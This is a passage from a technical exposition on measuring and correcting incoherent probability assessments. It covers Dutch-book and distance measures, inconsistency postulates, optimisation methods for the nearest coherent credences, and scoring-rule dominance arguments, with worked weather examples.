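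The theorem also provides a check on any program that calculates these measures. The guaranteed loss from any Dutch book within the stake limit is a lower bound on the distance to the coherent set, and the distance to any coherent assignment is an upper bound. If a program returns a Dutch book that guarantees a loss of $0.20 and a coherent assignment at a total distance of 0.2, then no Dutch book within the limit guarantees a larger loss and no coherent assignment is closer.

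Other limits on the stakes lead to other distances. If the squares of the stakes must sum to at most 1, the same four steps give the Euclidean distance. Limits on escrow give distances that rescale each change. For example, an agent with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three outcomes has a rate of loss of 1/3, which is the proportion by which the agent would have to cut all three credences to make them sum to 1.

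### What the equivalence leaves open

De Bona (2017), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, describes the equivalence as a gain for both communities because it gives the distances a meaning and the betting measures efficient methods of calculation. Someone scoring a questionnaire therefore doesn't need to choose between betting loss and distance as such. They still have to choose between counting the total change and counting the largest single change, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

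The theorem also doesn't show that an agent should adopt the nearest coherent credences. Konek discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. By Euclidean distance or largest change, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, but Joshua should move to 0.2 and 0.8 because of what he knows about the coin. By total absolute distance, the two pairs are equally close to his current credences, so this distance doesn't favour either. All three distances depend only on his stated credences and the logic of the event set, not on his evidence about the coin.

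De Bona and Staffel explain that if a credence q in A given B sets the price of a bet that is called off when B is false, the corresponding discrepancy is |P(A and B) − q × P(B)|. This is the difference between q and the coherent conditional probability, multiplied by the probability of B. The agent who had a credence of 0.8 in B and planned to adopt 0.4 instead of 0.5 on learning B therefore had a degree of incoherence of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If B had a probability of 0.01, even a plan that was off by 0.5 would add at most 0.005 to the total. A low score is therefore weak evidence that someone's credences conditional on unlikely events are close to coherent.

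### Three postulates that conflict

Another way to choose a measure is to list the properties it should have. According to Finger, Hunter proposed such postulates for ordinary logic and Thimm extended them to probabilities. Three of these postulates are relevant here.

*Consistency* requires the degree of incoherence to be zero if the credences are coherent and positive otherwise. For example, credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation must have degree zero, and credences of 0.5 and 0.6 must have a positive degree.

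The degree of incoherence should be *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the credences makes only a small change in the degree. If the credence in a proposition is 0.5 and the credence in its negation falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the degree should fall smoothly to zero. A measure that gives every incoherent set a score of 1 fails this test, because it stays at 1 until the credence in the negation reaches 0.5 and then drops straight to zero.

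*Independence* means that adding a credence that is not involved in any conflict leaves the degree of incoherence unchanged. If someone gives 0.5 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, adding a credence of 0.7 in an unrelated football result should make no difference.

To apply independence, we need to say when a credence takes part in a conflict. Logicians usually do this with minimal inconsistent subsets, which here are groups of credences that are incoherent but become coherent if we delete any one of them. A credence that belongs to no such group is called free, and independence says that free credences don't affect the degree of incoherence.

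De Bona and Finger proved that no measure satisfies all three postulates of consistency, independence and continuity, though any two are easy to satisfy together. The all-or-nothing measure satisfies consistency and independence, a measure that is always zero satisfies continuity and independence, and the ordinary distances satisfy consistency and continuity.

An example shows why. Suppose an agent has these credences:

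| Proposition | Credence |
|---|---|
| rainy | 0.5 |
| warm and rainy | 0.51 |
| rainy but not warm | 0.3 |

The first two credences form a minimal inconsistent subset, because "warm and rainy" entails "rainy" but has the higher credence. The third credence is free, because it is coherent with either of the others alone, and the full set of three isn't minimal since it contains the first two. By independence, the three credences together must have the same degree of incoherence as the first two.

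As the credence in "warm and rainy" falls gradually from 0.51 to 0.5, the first two credences become coherent, so by consistency and continuity their degree of incoherence falls to zero. The third credence stays free as long as any excess remains, so the degree for all three also falls to zero. But credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 are incoherent, because the last two add up to 0.8 when they should add up to the first. Consistency therefore requires a positive degree for them, which contradicts the zero that the other two postulates imply.

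### What minimal inconsistent subsets miss

Independence is the natural postulate to give up, because in the example the excess of 0.01 concealed a much larger conflict. Minimal inconsistent subsets work well when people repair a set of statements by deleting some of them, and deleting "warm and rainy" would remove the whole problem. But people usually repair probabilities by adjusting them. If the agent lowers "warm and rainy" to 0.5, the excess disappears, but the credence of 0.3 in "rainy but not warm" still conflicts with the rest.

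Counting minimal inconsistent subsets also doesn't measure how severe they are. Finger compares credences of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation with a credence of 0.1 in a contradiction. Each contains one minimal inconsistent subset, so both get a count of 1. A refinement divides each subset's contribution by the number of credences in it, which gives 1/2 for the pair and 1 for the contradiction. These scores depend only on the number of credences, so the pair would still get 1/2 if its credences were 0.5 and 0.500001.

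De Bona and Finger solve this by defining participation in a conflict in terms of repair. A repair replaces exact credences with ranges wide enough that some coherent assignment fits inside them all. It is minimal if narrowing any of its ranges would leave no coherent assignment that fits. A credence is innocuous if every minimal repair leaves it unchanged. The weakened postulate, called i-independence, requires only that innocuous credences make no difference to the degree of incoherence.

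In the original weather example, "warm" at 0.7 is innocuous because every minimal repair widens only "rainy" and "warm and rainy". The three distances are the same with or without "warm". In the example with "rainy but not warm", the credence of 0.3 is free but not innocuous, because one minimal repair widens it to a range from 0 to 0.3 and widens "warm and rainy" to a range from 0.5 to 0.51. The weakened postulate therefore allows this credence to raise the degree of incoherence. Adding it to the first two credences raises the total absolute distance from 0.01 to 0.31.

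Every innocuous credence is free, so i-independence is weaker than independence. All three ordinary distances satisfy i-independence, consistency and continuity. Infinitely many other measures do too, so the repaired postulates rule out bad measures but don't select a best one. They rule out the transposed KL divergence, at least for event sets with logical truths, because it jumps from zero to infinity as soon as a credence in a tautology drops below 1.

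Researchers are still looking for the best way to locate an inconsistency. In *Germane Conflicts*, De Bona and Hunter (2025) propose a list of properties for judging rival definitions of a conflict, along with a new definition based on substitution. Finding which answers to recheck requires such a definition, although measuring distance does not.

### Choosing a measure

The table compares the measures on three points. "Unrelated sets" are event sets with no logical connection between them, such as questions about the weather and questions about football.

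| Measure | Which violations count | Errors near 0 and 1 | As events are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total absolute distance (neutral/max) | all of them, in proportion to size | same as elsewhere | never falls; unrelated sets add up |
| Euclidean distance | all of them, large changes more heavily | same as elsewhere | never falls; squares of unrelated sets add up |
| Largest single change (neutral/sum) | only the worst | same as elsewhere | never falls; the higher of two unrelated sets decides |
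| Binary KL divergence, either direction | all of them, large changes more heavily | graver, sometimes infinitely | never falls; unrelated sets add up |

Total absolute distance, which equals neutral/max, is a sensible default for measuring the overall degree of incoherence. The largest change, which equals neutral/sum, suits a search for the worst conflict. KL divergence is preferable when the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 matters, as it does for rare disasters, provided nobody has rounded the credences to 0 or 1.

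Rounding can give coherent credences a nonzero score on the other measures, so a score small enough to come from rounding is not evidence that the underlying credences are incoherent. If a person rounds coherent credences to two decimal places, each number moves by at most 0.005. The largest change is then at most 0.005, but the total absolute distance can reach 0.005 per credence, or 0.07 for fourteen credences. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for four decimal places, so rounding could account for no more than 0.00005 of the models' scores.

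Scores from different event sets are not directly comparable under any of these measures. The length of the questionnaire, already a problem for neutral/max, affects the other measures too. Suppose a forecaster gives credences that sum to 1.02 for every claim and its negation. Going from one pair to a hundred unrelated pairs raises the total absolute distance from 0.02 to 2 and the Euclidean distance from 0.014 to 0.14. The largest change to any single credence stays at 0.01, but only because the errors are all equal. If the errors vary, the largest one tends to grow with the length of the list, because there are more chances for a large error.

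Dividing by the number of credences corrects the total absolute distance in this example, but it cannot correct for differences in logical richness, or how tightly the propositions constrain each other. Consider a forecaster whose every credence is 0.05 too high. If asked about four unrelated claims, this forecaster scores zero on every measure, because any four numbers from 0 to 1 are coherent there. If asked about two claims and their negations, the same forecaster has a total absolute distance of 0.2, even though the number of credences and the size of the errors are the same. The highest possible score per credence also varies. The total absolute distance can reach 1 for either a single tautology or a claim and its negation, so the maximum per credence is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

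Comparisons are safest when everyone assesses the same set of events, with the same wording and the same number of decimal places. Anyone who reports a degree of incoherence should also publish the propositions and their logical relations, since a score of 0.2 means little without them.

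## Computing the nearest coherent credences

Calculating the distance to the coherent set also gives the nearest coherent credences, because the calculation finds the point in that set where the distance is smallest. Standard optimisation software can do this once someone has listed the worlds and chosen a distance measure.

### From worlds to corrected credences

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the worlds. Write out every combination of truth values for the propositions and delete the combinations that logic rules out.
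2. Build a matrix M with one row for each proposition and one column for each world. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if proposition i is true in world j, and 0 if it is false.
3. Give each world j an unknown weight πⱼ. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The credence pᵢ in proposition i is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, which is Mᵢ₁π₁ + Mᵢ₂π₂ + … across the row.
4. Search for the weights that bring the credences pᵢ as close as possible to the stated credences qᵢ.
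5. Read off the pᵢ. These are the corrected credences.

The matrix for the weather example is:

| | warm and rainy | warm, not rainy | rainy, not warm | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "rainy" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "warm and rainy" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any weights produce coherent credences, so nobody has to work out the inequalities that bound the coherent set. The weather example has only four such inequalities, but larger event sets can have a great many.

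The choice of distance determines what the software minimises in step 4:

| Distance | Minimise | Extra constraints | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total absolute | u₁ + … + uₙ | −uᵢ ≤ pᵢ − qᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i | linear programme |
| Largest single change | u | −u ≤ pᵢ − qᵢ ≤ u for every i | linear programme |
| Euclidean | (p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)² | none | quadratic programme |
| Binary KL divergence | f(p₁, q₁) + … + f(pₙ, qₙ) | none | convex programme |

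Absolute values are not linear, so the linear programmes use extra variables as upper bounds on the sizes of the changes. Minimising these bounds makes them equal to the sizes. Linear programmes are convex, and so are the other three problems. In a convex problem, any solution that no small adjustment can improve is optimal overall, so the software cannot stop at a merely local minimum.

### The weather example

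The stated credences are 0.7 for "warm", 0.1 for "rainy" and 0.3 for "warm and rainy". Under every distance, the nearest coherent credences give "rainy" and "warm and rainy" the same value, c. For Euclidean distance, c is the ordinary average of 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.2.

For KL divergence with the coherent value first, the slope of f(c, q) as c changes is the log odds of c minus the log odds of q, where the log odds of x are ln(x/(1 − x)). The total is smallest when the slopes sum to zero, so the log odds of c must be the average of the two stated log odds. The log odds are −2.197 for 0.1 and −0.847 for 0.3, and their average is −1.522, which corresponds to a credence of 0.179.

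Any c from 0.1 to 0.3 minimizes the absolute distance. Only c = 0.2 minimizes the largest-change distance, but the credence in "warm" can then move by up to 0.1 in either direction without increasing the largest change.

| Distance | "warm" | "rainy" and "warm and rainy" |
|---|---|---|
| Total absolute | 0.7 | any common value from 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Largest single change | anything from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 |
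| Euclidean | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| KL, coherent value first | 0.7 | 0.179 |
| KL, stated value first | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The Euclidean solution gives the four worlds weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0 and 0.3, in the order of the matrix. It therefore assigns zero probability to rain without warmth, although the agent never expressed an opinion about that. Zero weights are typical because the point of a convex set nearest to a point outside it always lies on the boundary, and in this example every face of the boundary gives some world zero weight. A user should take only the corrected credences from the solution and not treat the weights as the agent's opinions about the worlds.

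### When the answer is unique

Hess and Levine prove that there is only one nearest coherent assignment if the loss function is strictly convex, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two different assignments is always lower than the average of their losses. If two coherent assignments were tied for nearest, their midpoint would also be coherent, because the coherent set is convex. The midpoint would have a lower loss than either, so neither could have been nearest.

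Squared Euclidean distance is strictly convex, and so are both forms of KL divergence when the stated credences are strictly between 0 and 1. The two linear measures are not strictly convex. In the weather example, common values of 0.1 and 0.3 both have an absolute distance of 0.2, and so does their midpoint.

A linear programming solver normally returns one of the tied answers without warning that others exist, so one solver might return 0.1 for "rainy" and another 0.3. Baioletti and Capotorti (2015), in *Efficient L1-based probability assessments correction*, make their corrections by minimizing absolute distance and note that the solution is not unique in general.

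The user can handle ties in two simple ways. The first is to find the full range of each credence by holding the distance at its minimum and running the programme twice more for that credence, once to find its lowest possible value and once to find its highest. The second is to choose the unique tied answer with the smallest Euclidean distance from the stated credences. In the weather example, the second method gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 for both linear measures.

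Even when the corrected credences are unique, the weights may not be. If the event set contains only "warm" at 0.7 and "rainy" at 0.2, the credences are already coherent, but the weight on "warm and rainy" can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The procedure doesn't determine probabilities for propositions outside the event set.

### Weights for more reliable answers

Because some answers deserve more trust than others, we multiply each proposition's term in the total by a reliability weight. If the credence in "warm and rainy" gets three times the weight of the credence in "rainy", the common value is (0.1 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.25 by Euclidean distance, and 0.234 by KL divergence with the coherent value first.

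With absolute distance, if "warm and rainy" has even a slightly higher reliability weight than "rainy", it stays at 0.3 and only the credence in "rainy" changes.

The correction for repeated answers also depends on the choice of distance. Suppose a forecaster answers three wordings of one question with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The three propositions are true in the same worlds, so their corrected credences must be equal. Absolute distance gives the median, 0.3, which does not depend on how extreme the outlier is. Euclidean distance gives the mean, 0.467. The largest-change distance gives 0.55, halfway between the lowest and highest answers, so the outlier affects this result most.

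Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues (2006) point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that, for Euclidean distance, N answers to the same question can be replaced by their average with a weight of N. They use this shortcut to combine forecasts from a panel. They put all the forecasts into one event set, and the projection produces a single coherent set. If every forecaster is coherent and answers the same questions, the result is the ordinary average. Unlike averaging, the method also produces coherent forecasts when some forecasters are incoherent or skip questions.

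### Why large event sets are hard

The number of worlds can double with each new claim. Ten logically independent claims have 1,024 worlds, and thirty have more than a billion. The number can grow much more slowly when claims are logically related. Andrews and Sarkar ask for the probabilities of 14 events about a stock's return on one day, but the events are all built from four ranges of returns, so there are only four worlds. Their questions about four successive days involve only 256 worlds.

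Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether credences are coherent probabilistic satisfiability. It is NP-complete, and Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, explains the two halves of this classification:

- A short proof of coherence always exists. If credences in k propositions are coherent, some distribution with positive weight on at most k + 1 worlds produces them. Anyone who has those worlds and weights can check them quickly.
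- The problem is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. That is the special case in which every credence is 1.

Finding the nearest coherent credences is at least as hard as deciding whether the stated credences are coherent, because a distance of zero means they are. An algorithm that decides every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) exists only if P = NP, which remains an open question. This difficulty concerns the worst cases, and several methods work well on large event sets used in practice.

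### Column generation

Column generation avoids writing out the whole matrix. It starts with a few worlds and adds others only when they would improve the answer. For the linear measures, each round has a simple interpretation in terms of bets:

1. Solve the programme using only the worlds listed so far. Besides the weights, the solver returns the stakes of the best Dutch book for an opponent who assumes that no other worlds exist.
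2. Look for an unlisted world in which the agent would lose less on those stakes than the current guaranteed loss.
3. If there is one, add its column to the matrix and repeat.
4. If there is none, the stakes guarantee the loss in every world, so the current answer is the nearest.

The search in step 2 is a satisfiability problem. Finger translates the condition on the new world into a logical formula and gives it to a satisfiability solver, a type of program that can often handle very large formulas.

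Finger's own version only decides coherence. It begins with a list that may include logically impossible worlds, and then tries to move all the probability onto possible ones. In the weather example, the starting list reproduces the stated credences with these weights:

| "warm" | "rainy" | "warm and rainy" | Weight | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | 0.3 | yes |
| true | false | false | 0.4 | yes |
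| true | false | true | 0.2 | no |
| true | true | true | 0.1 | yes |

The algorithm cannot assign the 0.2 in the third row to any possible world without changing a credence, so it reports that the credences are incoherent.

### Local constraint sets

A faster but less exact method enforces coherence on small groups of propositions. Predd and colleagues group each proposition with its negation, and each conjunction or disjunction with its two parts, so no group has more than three propositions. The algorithm projects the credences in one group at a time onto the set of coherent credences for that group, and cycles through the groups repeatedly.

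One test of the method used 1,598 forecasts that 47 MBA students had made about stocks. The events came from thirty basic claims, so a full matrix could need over a billion columns. The algorithm took about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer. It converged within ten passes through the forecasts on all five data sets tested.

One of the two things the method gives up is full coherence, since credences can be coherent within every group but incoherent overall. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to each of three claims and 0 to the conjunction of each pair. Each conjunction's credence is coherent with those of its two claims, so no group shows a violation. But the zeros imply that at most one claim can be true, and the probabilities of three mutually exclusive claims cannot sum to 1.5. The total absolute distance from these credences to the coherent set is 0.5.

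*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes this trade-off as a ladder. For any fixed group size, checking all the groups takes polynomial time, and the largest violation in any group never exceeds the full largest-change distance. A local check can therefore prove that credences are incoherent but not that they are coherent.

The result may also be coherent but not the nearest coherent point. Suppose someone gives 0.3 to rain somewhere in France, 0.4 to rain in Paris and 0.9 to rain in Lyon. The nearest coherent credences by Euclidean distance are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. If the algorithm corrects France and Paris first, both become 0.35. Correcting France and Lyon then moves both to 0.625, and the algorithm stops at 0.625, 0.35 and 0.625. Lowering Paris from 0.4 to 0.35 was unnecessary, because correcting France and Lyon alone would have raised France to 0.6, above Paris.

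A variant called Dykstra's algorithm fixes this by undoing a group's previous correction before projecting onto that group again. In the example, it restores the credence in Paris to 0.4 and reaches the nearest point in its second pass. It still enforces coherence only within the groups.

Predd and colleagues wanted to speed up the simulated annealing method that Osherson and Vardi (2006) proposed in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*. Simulated annealing is a random search that keeps changes that reduce the distance and occasionally accepts one that increases it, to avoid getting stuck. The method can handle more complicated logical relations, but it took hours on the stock forecasts. Neither simulated annealing nor the use of local groups seems to lose much accuracy on those forecasts. When Predd and colleagues corrected each student's forecasts separately, the average Brier score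 was 0.273 with local groups and 0.272 with an exact quadratic programme. Osherson and Vardi had reported 0.276 for simulated annealing.

### Conditional credences

A questionnaire may also ask for the probability of A given B, which is P(A and B)/P(B) when B has positive probability. Checking whether a stated value q is coherent remains a linear problem, because P(A and B) = q × P(B) is a linear constraint on the world weights. Correcting the value is harder because the corrected credence is also unknown, so the constraint multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear.

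The coherent set also stops being convex. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, illustrate this with three credences in one claim under different conditions. For example, the claim could be that a train is late, and the conditions could be snow, wind, and snow or wind. Credences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, in that order, are coherent if wind is much more common than snow, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent if snow is much more common. Their midpoint, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, is incoherent because a train that is late on half of snowy days and half of windy days must be late on at least a third of the days with snow or wind. The argument for uniqueness fails here because it requires the midpoint to be coherent.

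Capotorti and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a suitable measure. They multiply each credence's KL divergence by the probability of its condition and minimise the total

P(B₁) × f(p₁, q₁) + … + P(Bₙ) × f(pₙ, qₙ)

where pᵢ is the coherent credence in Aᵢ given Bᵢ. They consider only distributions in which at least one of the conditions is certain to hold. The total is convex in the world weights, even though the set of coherent conditional credences is not convex. If the solution gives every condition a positive probability, the corrected credences are unique. In the train example, credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 become about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.22.

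If the solution gives some condition a probability of zero, it leaves the credence given that condition undetermined. The procedure then repeats on only the undetermined credences until all of them have values. Stated credences of exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment because the logarithms are undefined at those values. Capotorti and colleagues reported in 2009 that standard software could handle tens of events. *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2023) reduced the memory requirement from exponential to polynomial by using mixed integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

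A linear programme is still possible if the user measures each discrepancy by a called-off bet, as |P(A and B) − q × P(B)|. The event set should then include B, because otherwise the programme can remove the discrepancy by giving B a probability of zero. Asking for the probabilities of "A and B" and B instead of the conditional probability also keeps all the constraints linear.

### Checking the matrix

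An error in the matrix can produce a plausible but wrong answer. A missing world makes the coherent set too small, so coherent credences can appear incoherent. Including an impossible world makes the set too large, which can hide real violations. Comparing the distance with the guaranteed betting loss won't expose either error, because both calculations use the same matrix.

The weather example reveals the mistake of including an impossible world in which "warm" and "warm and rainy" are true but "rainy" is false, because the programme then reports a distance of zero for incoherent credences. It doesn't reveal the omission of "rainy, not warm", because the nearest coherent credences give that world no weight. To detect this omission, the user needs to test credences that are known to be coherent, such as 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. If the column is missing, the programme reports a total absolute distance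 of 0.3 for these instead of zero.

A few tests catch most mistakes:

- Enter lists of 0s and 1s as if they were credences. Every possible combination of truth values should have a distance of zero, and every impossible one a positive distance. Someone who didn't build the matrix should decide which are possible.
- Enter frequencies from real records. If the propositions are about the weather, the proportions of warm, rainy, and warm and rainy days in any one set of days should have a distance of zero.
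- Compare the rows. The rows for a claim and its negation should add up to 1 in every column, and a conjunction's row should have a 1 exactly where both its parts do.
- Run an incoherent example with a known answer. Under the largest-change distance, for instance, Andrews and Sarkar's credences of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 should become 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056.

The matrix must also match the exact wording of the questions. Each of Andrews and Sarkar's ranges includes its lower limit but not its upper limit, so a return of exactly 0 falls into only one of them. If the ranges were worded "from −1 to 0" and "from 0 to 1", a return of 0 would fall into both, and the matrix would need another column.

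## What replacing credences with the nearest coherent ones guarantees

If the distance used for the projection matches the scoring rule, the nearest coherent credences dominate the stated ones, meaning that their total penalty is lower in every world.

De Finetti proved this for the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth value. He had already defined coherence through bets. But according to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried that an agent might adjust the announced prices to exploit the opponent's likely opinions. A scoring rule involves no opponent, and the Brier score is strictly proper, so the agent expects the best score from stating their real credences.

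### The gain in the weather example

The agent gives "warm" 0.7, "rainy" 0.1 and "warm and rainy" 0.3. Projection by Euclidean distance changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. Adding up the squared errors gives the total penalty in each world:

| World | Stated credences | Corrected credences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm and rainy | 1.39 | 1.37 | 0.02 |
| warm, not rainy | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| rainy, not warm | 1.39 | 1.17 | 0.22 |
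| neither | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

The smallest gain, 0.02, is the squared distance between the two sets of credences, 0.1² + 0.1².

The guarantee covers only the total penalty. If the day is warm and rainy, the correction lowers the penalty for "rainy" from 0.81 to 0.64 but raises the penalty for "warm and rainy" from 0.49 to 0.64, so someone who needs only the second probability does worse.

### Proof for the Brier score

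Let q be the stated credences, p their projection and v the list of truth values in some world. The Brier penalty for q in that world is the squared distance |q − v|².

1. *The angle at p is at least a right angle.* The straight line from p to v lies inside the coherent set, because the set is convex and contains both points. If the angle between this line and the line from p to q were acute, a small step from p towards v would lead closer to q. But p is already the closest coherent point. In symbols, (q − p)·(v − p) ≤ 0.
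2. *Expand the penalty.* |q − v|² = |q − p|² + |p − v|² − 2(q − p)·(v − p). By step 1, the last term adds zero or more.
3. *Compare.* Therefore |q − v|² − |p − v|² ≥ |q − p|², so the penalty falls by at least the squared distance. ∎

The gain is exactly the squared distance in every world that has positive weight in p. Since p is the weighted average of these worlds, the products in step 1 average to zero over them. None of the products is positive, so all of them are zero. In the weather example, "rainy, not warm" is the only world with zero weight and the only one with a larger gain.

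No rival dominates a coherent set of credences. The coherent set has the lowest expected penalty under the world weights that produce it, so any rival must have a higher penalty in at least one world.

The proof uses only the facts that the coherent set is convex and contains every world. The set of credences that satisfy the constraints on one small group of propositions also has these properties. Each projection in a local-group algorithm therefore lowers the Brier penalty in every world by at least the square of the step's length, even if the final credences are not fully coherent.

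### Dominance as an argument for coherence

Philosophers use dominance to explain what is wrong with incoherence without mentioning money. On this view, the purpose of credences is to be close to the truth, and credences are defective if some alternative is certain to be closer. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* treats a scoring rule as a tool for evaluating someone's opinions, not as a penalty the person tries to avoid. The evaluation doesn't assume that people choose their credences.

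Joyce first gave this argument in 1998 and later corrected it, conceding that the original conditions on measures of accuracy were stronger than necessary and that some weren't well justified. The 1998 paper also didn't adequately defend the claim that coherent credences are never dominated, or the claim that being dominated is a defect.

Some corrections can be justified with almost no assumptions about how to measure accuracy. If an agent's credence in a tautology is 0.8, raising it to 0.9 brings it closer to the truth in every world, so accuracy improves on any measure that increases with closeness to the truth. Correcting a violation of additivity requires stronger assumptions, because it usually moves some credences away from the truth, and whether the other changes outweigh that loss depends on the scoring rule.

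### Each scoring rule has its own distance

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extend de Finetti's theorem to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. They show that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every world, and that no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every world. They left open what happens when the penalty can jump as the credence changes. Schervish and colleagues show that under such a rule, there may be no coherent set that does at least as well as a given incoherent set in every world.

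To find the dominating credences, we need the divergence that matches the rule. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for credence x in a true proposition, and s(0, x) the penalty if it is false. If the probability of the proposition is p, the divergence from p to a stated credence q is the extra penalty we expect from stating q instead of p:

d(p, q) = [p s(1, q) + (1 − p) s(0, q)] − [p s(1, p) + (1 − p) s(0, p)]

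For the Brier score, this simplifies to (p − q)². The log score penalises a credence by −ln x, where x is the probability it gives to the actual truth value. Its matching divergence is the binary KL divergence with the coherent value as the first argument. Hess and Levine use the general formula to show that the guaranteed gain is at least the smallest total divergence from the coherent set.

This holds because these measures, called Bregman divergences, satisfy an inequality that replaces the obtuse angle in the Brier proof. If p is the projection of q by such a divergence, then d(v, q) ≥ d(v, p) + d(p, q) for every world v, where each d is the total over all the propositions. For the Brier and log scores, d(v, q) is the penalty for q in world v, so replacing q with p lowers the penalty by at least d(p, q).

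A projection made for one rule may raise the penalty under another. In the weather example, every correction below leaves "warm" at 0.7 and gives the other two propositions a common value. The last two columns show the change in the Brier penalty:

| Correction | Common value | No rain | Warm and rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| KL, coherent value first | 0.179 | −0.036 | +0.048 |
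| Total absolute, one solution | 0.1 | −0.08 | +0.32 |
| Total absolute, another solution | 0.3 | +0.08 | −0.32 |
| Euclidean, triple weight on "warm and rainy" | 0.25 | +0.025 | −0.175 |

Only common values between about 0.194 and 0.224 reduce the Brier penalty in every world. The KL correction does guarantee a gain of 0.067 under the log score, and the weighted correction guarantees an improvement in the Brier score with the same weights. No strictly proper scoring rule matches the total absolute corrections. Predd and colleagues calculate that if the penalty were the absolute error, an agent with credence 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.47 for stating 0.65, giving the agent an incentive to exaggerate.

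Users should therefore choose the scoring rule first and then project with its divergence, because the linear programme for total absolute distance may return credences that score worse than the originals.

Under the log score, the nearest coherent credences may not do better in every world when an agent is certain of something. For example, KL projection changes credences of 0 in rain and 0.9 in no rain to 0 and 1. This lowers the penalty if it stays dry, but if it rains the penalty is infinite both before and after. The theorem still holds, because credences of 0.01 and 0.99 do better than the original ones in both worlds. Predd and colleagues handle such cases in general by mixing into the projection a little weight on the worlds to which it gives probability 0.

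### Moving part of the way

A person with many opinions may find it too hard to work out the nearest coherent credences. De Bona and Staffel argue that approximating coherence is still worthwhile, because a partial correction can also guarantee a gain. Their result applies to moves along the straight line from the stated credences to the nearest coherent ones, as measured by the matching divergence, and requires the penalty to be a convex function of the credence.

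Suppose the agent moves a fraction λ of the way from q to p. By convexity, the new penalty in any world is at most (1 − λ) times the penalty for q plus λ times the penalty for p. Since p has a lower penalty than q in every world, this average is below the penalty for q.

For the Brier score, moving a fraction λ of the way to the nearest coherent credences guarantees λ(2 − λ) times the gain guaranteed by the full correction. In the weather example, moving halfway gives "rainy" 0.15 and "warm and rainy" 0.25, and guarantees a gain of 0.015, compared with 0.02 for the full correction. Moving a tenth of the way guarantees 19% of the full gain.

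The guaranteed betting loss falls as well. If an agent moves a fraction λ of the way to any coherent point, the total absolute distance to the coherent set falls by at least that fraction. In the example, moving halfway cuts the distance from 0.2 to 0.1.

Other moves towards coherence can make an agent less accurate. Suppose an agent gives heads and tails a credence of 0.2 each, then raises tails to 0.5. The sum is closer to 1, and the neutral/sum rate falls from 0.3 to 0.15. But if the coin lands heads, the Brier penalty is 0.89 instead of 0.68.

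### Incoherence as accuracy forgone

When we measure incoherence by the divergence that matches a scoring rule, the degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that any rival credences can guarantee.

We already know that the projection p guarantees an improvement of at least d(p, q). No rival can guarantee more. Under the world weights that produce p, p has the lowest possible average penalty, so no rival's average improvement over q exceeds that of p, which is d(p, q). A rival's guaranteed improvement cannot exceed its average improvement, so it cannot exceed d(p, q).

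This gives the degree of incoherence a meaning similar to that of guaranteed betting loss. In the weather example, a degree of 0.02 means that the agent misses a guaranteed reduction of 0.02 in the total Brier penalty. The person who gives heads and tails 0.2 each misses a reduction of 0.18, because credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would lower the penalty from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands.

To conclude that the agent who forgoes less has better credences, we need the further premise that a smaller missed opportunity is a smaller fault. An analogy with money makes this premise plausible, since someone who turns down a certain extra $90 seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a certain extra $1. But the second person may still end up poorer if their other options were worse. The premise supports the claim that less incoherent credences are better in one respect, and people who care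 only about final accuracy could reasonably reject the premise.

### Comparisons that change with the evidence

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* tests rankings of this kind on two agents with opinions about a coin's chance θ of landing tails. Agent A spreads credence over the possible chances with density 1/(1 − θ), and agent B with density 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). A coherent density integrates to 1. B's integral is π and A's is infinite, so B is less incoherent.

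Each agent tosses the coin once and multiplies the old density by the chance of the observed result. B's total falls to π/2 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A's total remains infinite after tails, but after heads A's density becomes 1 everywhere, which is coherent. Heads therefore reverses the ranking, although both agents respond to the evidence in the same way.

The reversal depends on leaving out the usual last step of Bayes' rule, which divides the new density by its total. The paper omits this step because it would erase the incoherence that the ranking is meant to measure. But without it, even an agent who starts with a coherent density of 1 everywhere has a total of 1/2 after seeing tails. If both agents include the step whenever they can, heads makes both coherent and tails leaves only A incoherent, so A never becomes more coherent than B.

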